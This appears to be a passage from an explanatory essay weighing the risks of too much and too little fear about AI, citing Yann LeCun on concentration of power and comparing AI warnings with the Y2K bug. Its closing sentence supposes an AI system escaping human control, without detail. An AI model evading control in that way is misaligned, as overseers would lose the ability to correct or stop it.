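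Fear can also give power to the wrong people. Yann LeCun thinks the greatest danger is a few organisations controlling AI, because AI will come to filter all our information. Strict rules could make that more likely if only the largest companies could afford to comply. Governments may even speed up development if their greatest fear is that a rival will get there first.

The harm from too little fear is harder to see until something goes wrong. Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people fixed the problems in time. But programmers fixed Y2K because their employers took the warnings seriously and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. They also knew what the fault was and the deadline for fixing it. AI developers have no such deadline, and they might not get the chance to repair a machine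 once it had escaped human control.
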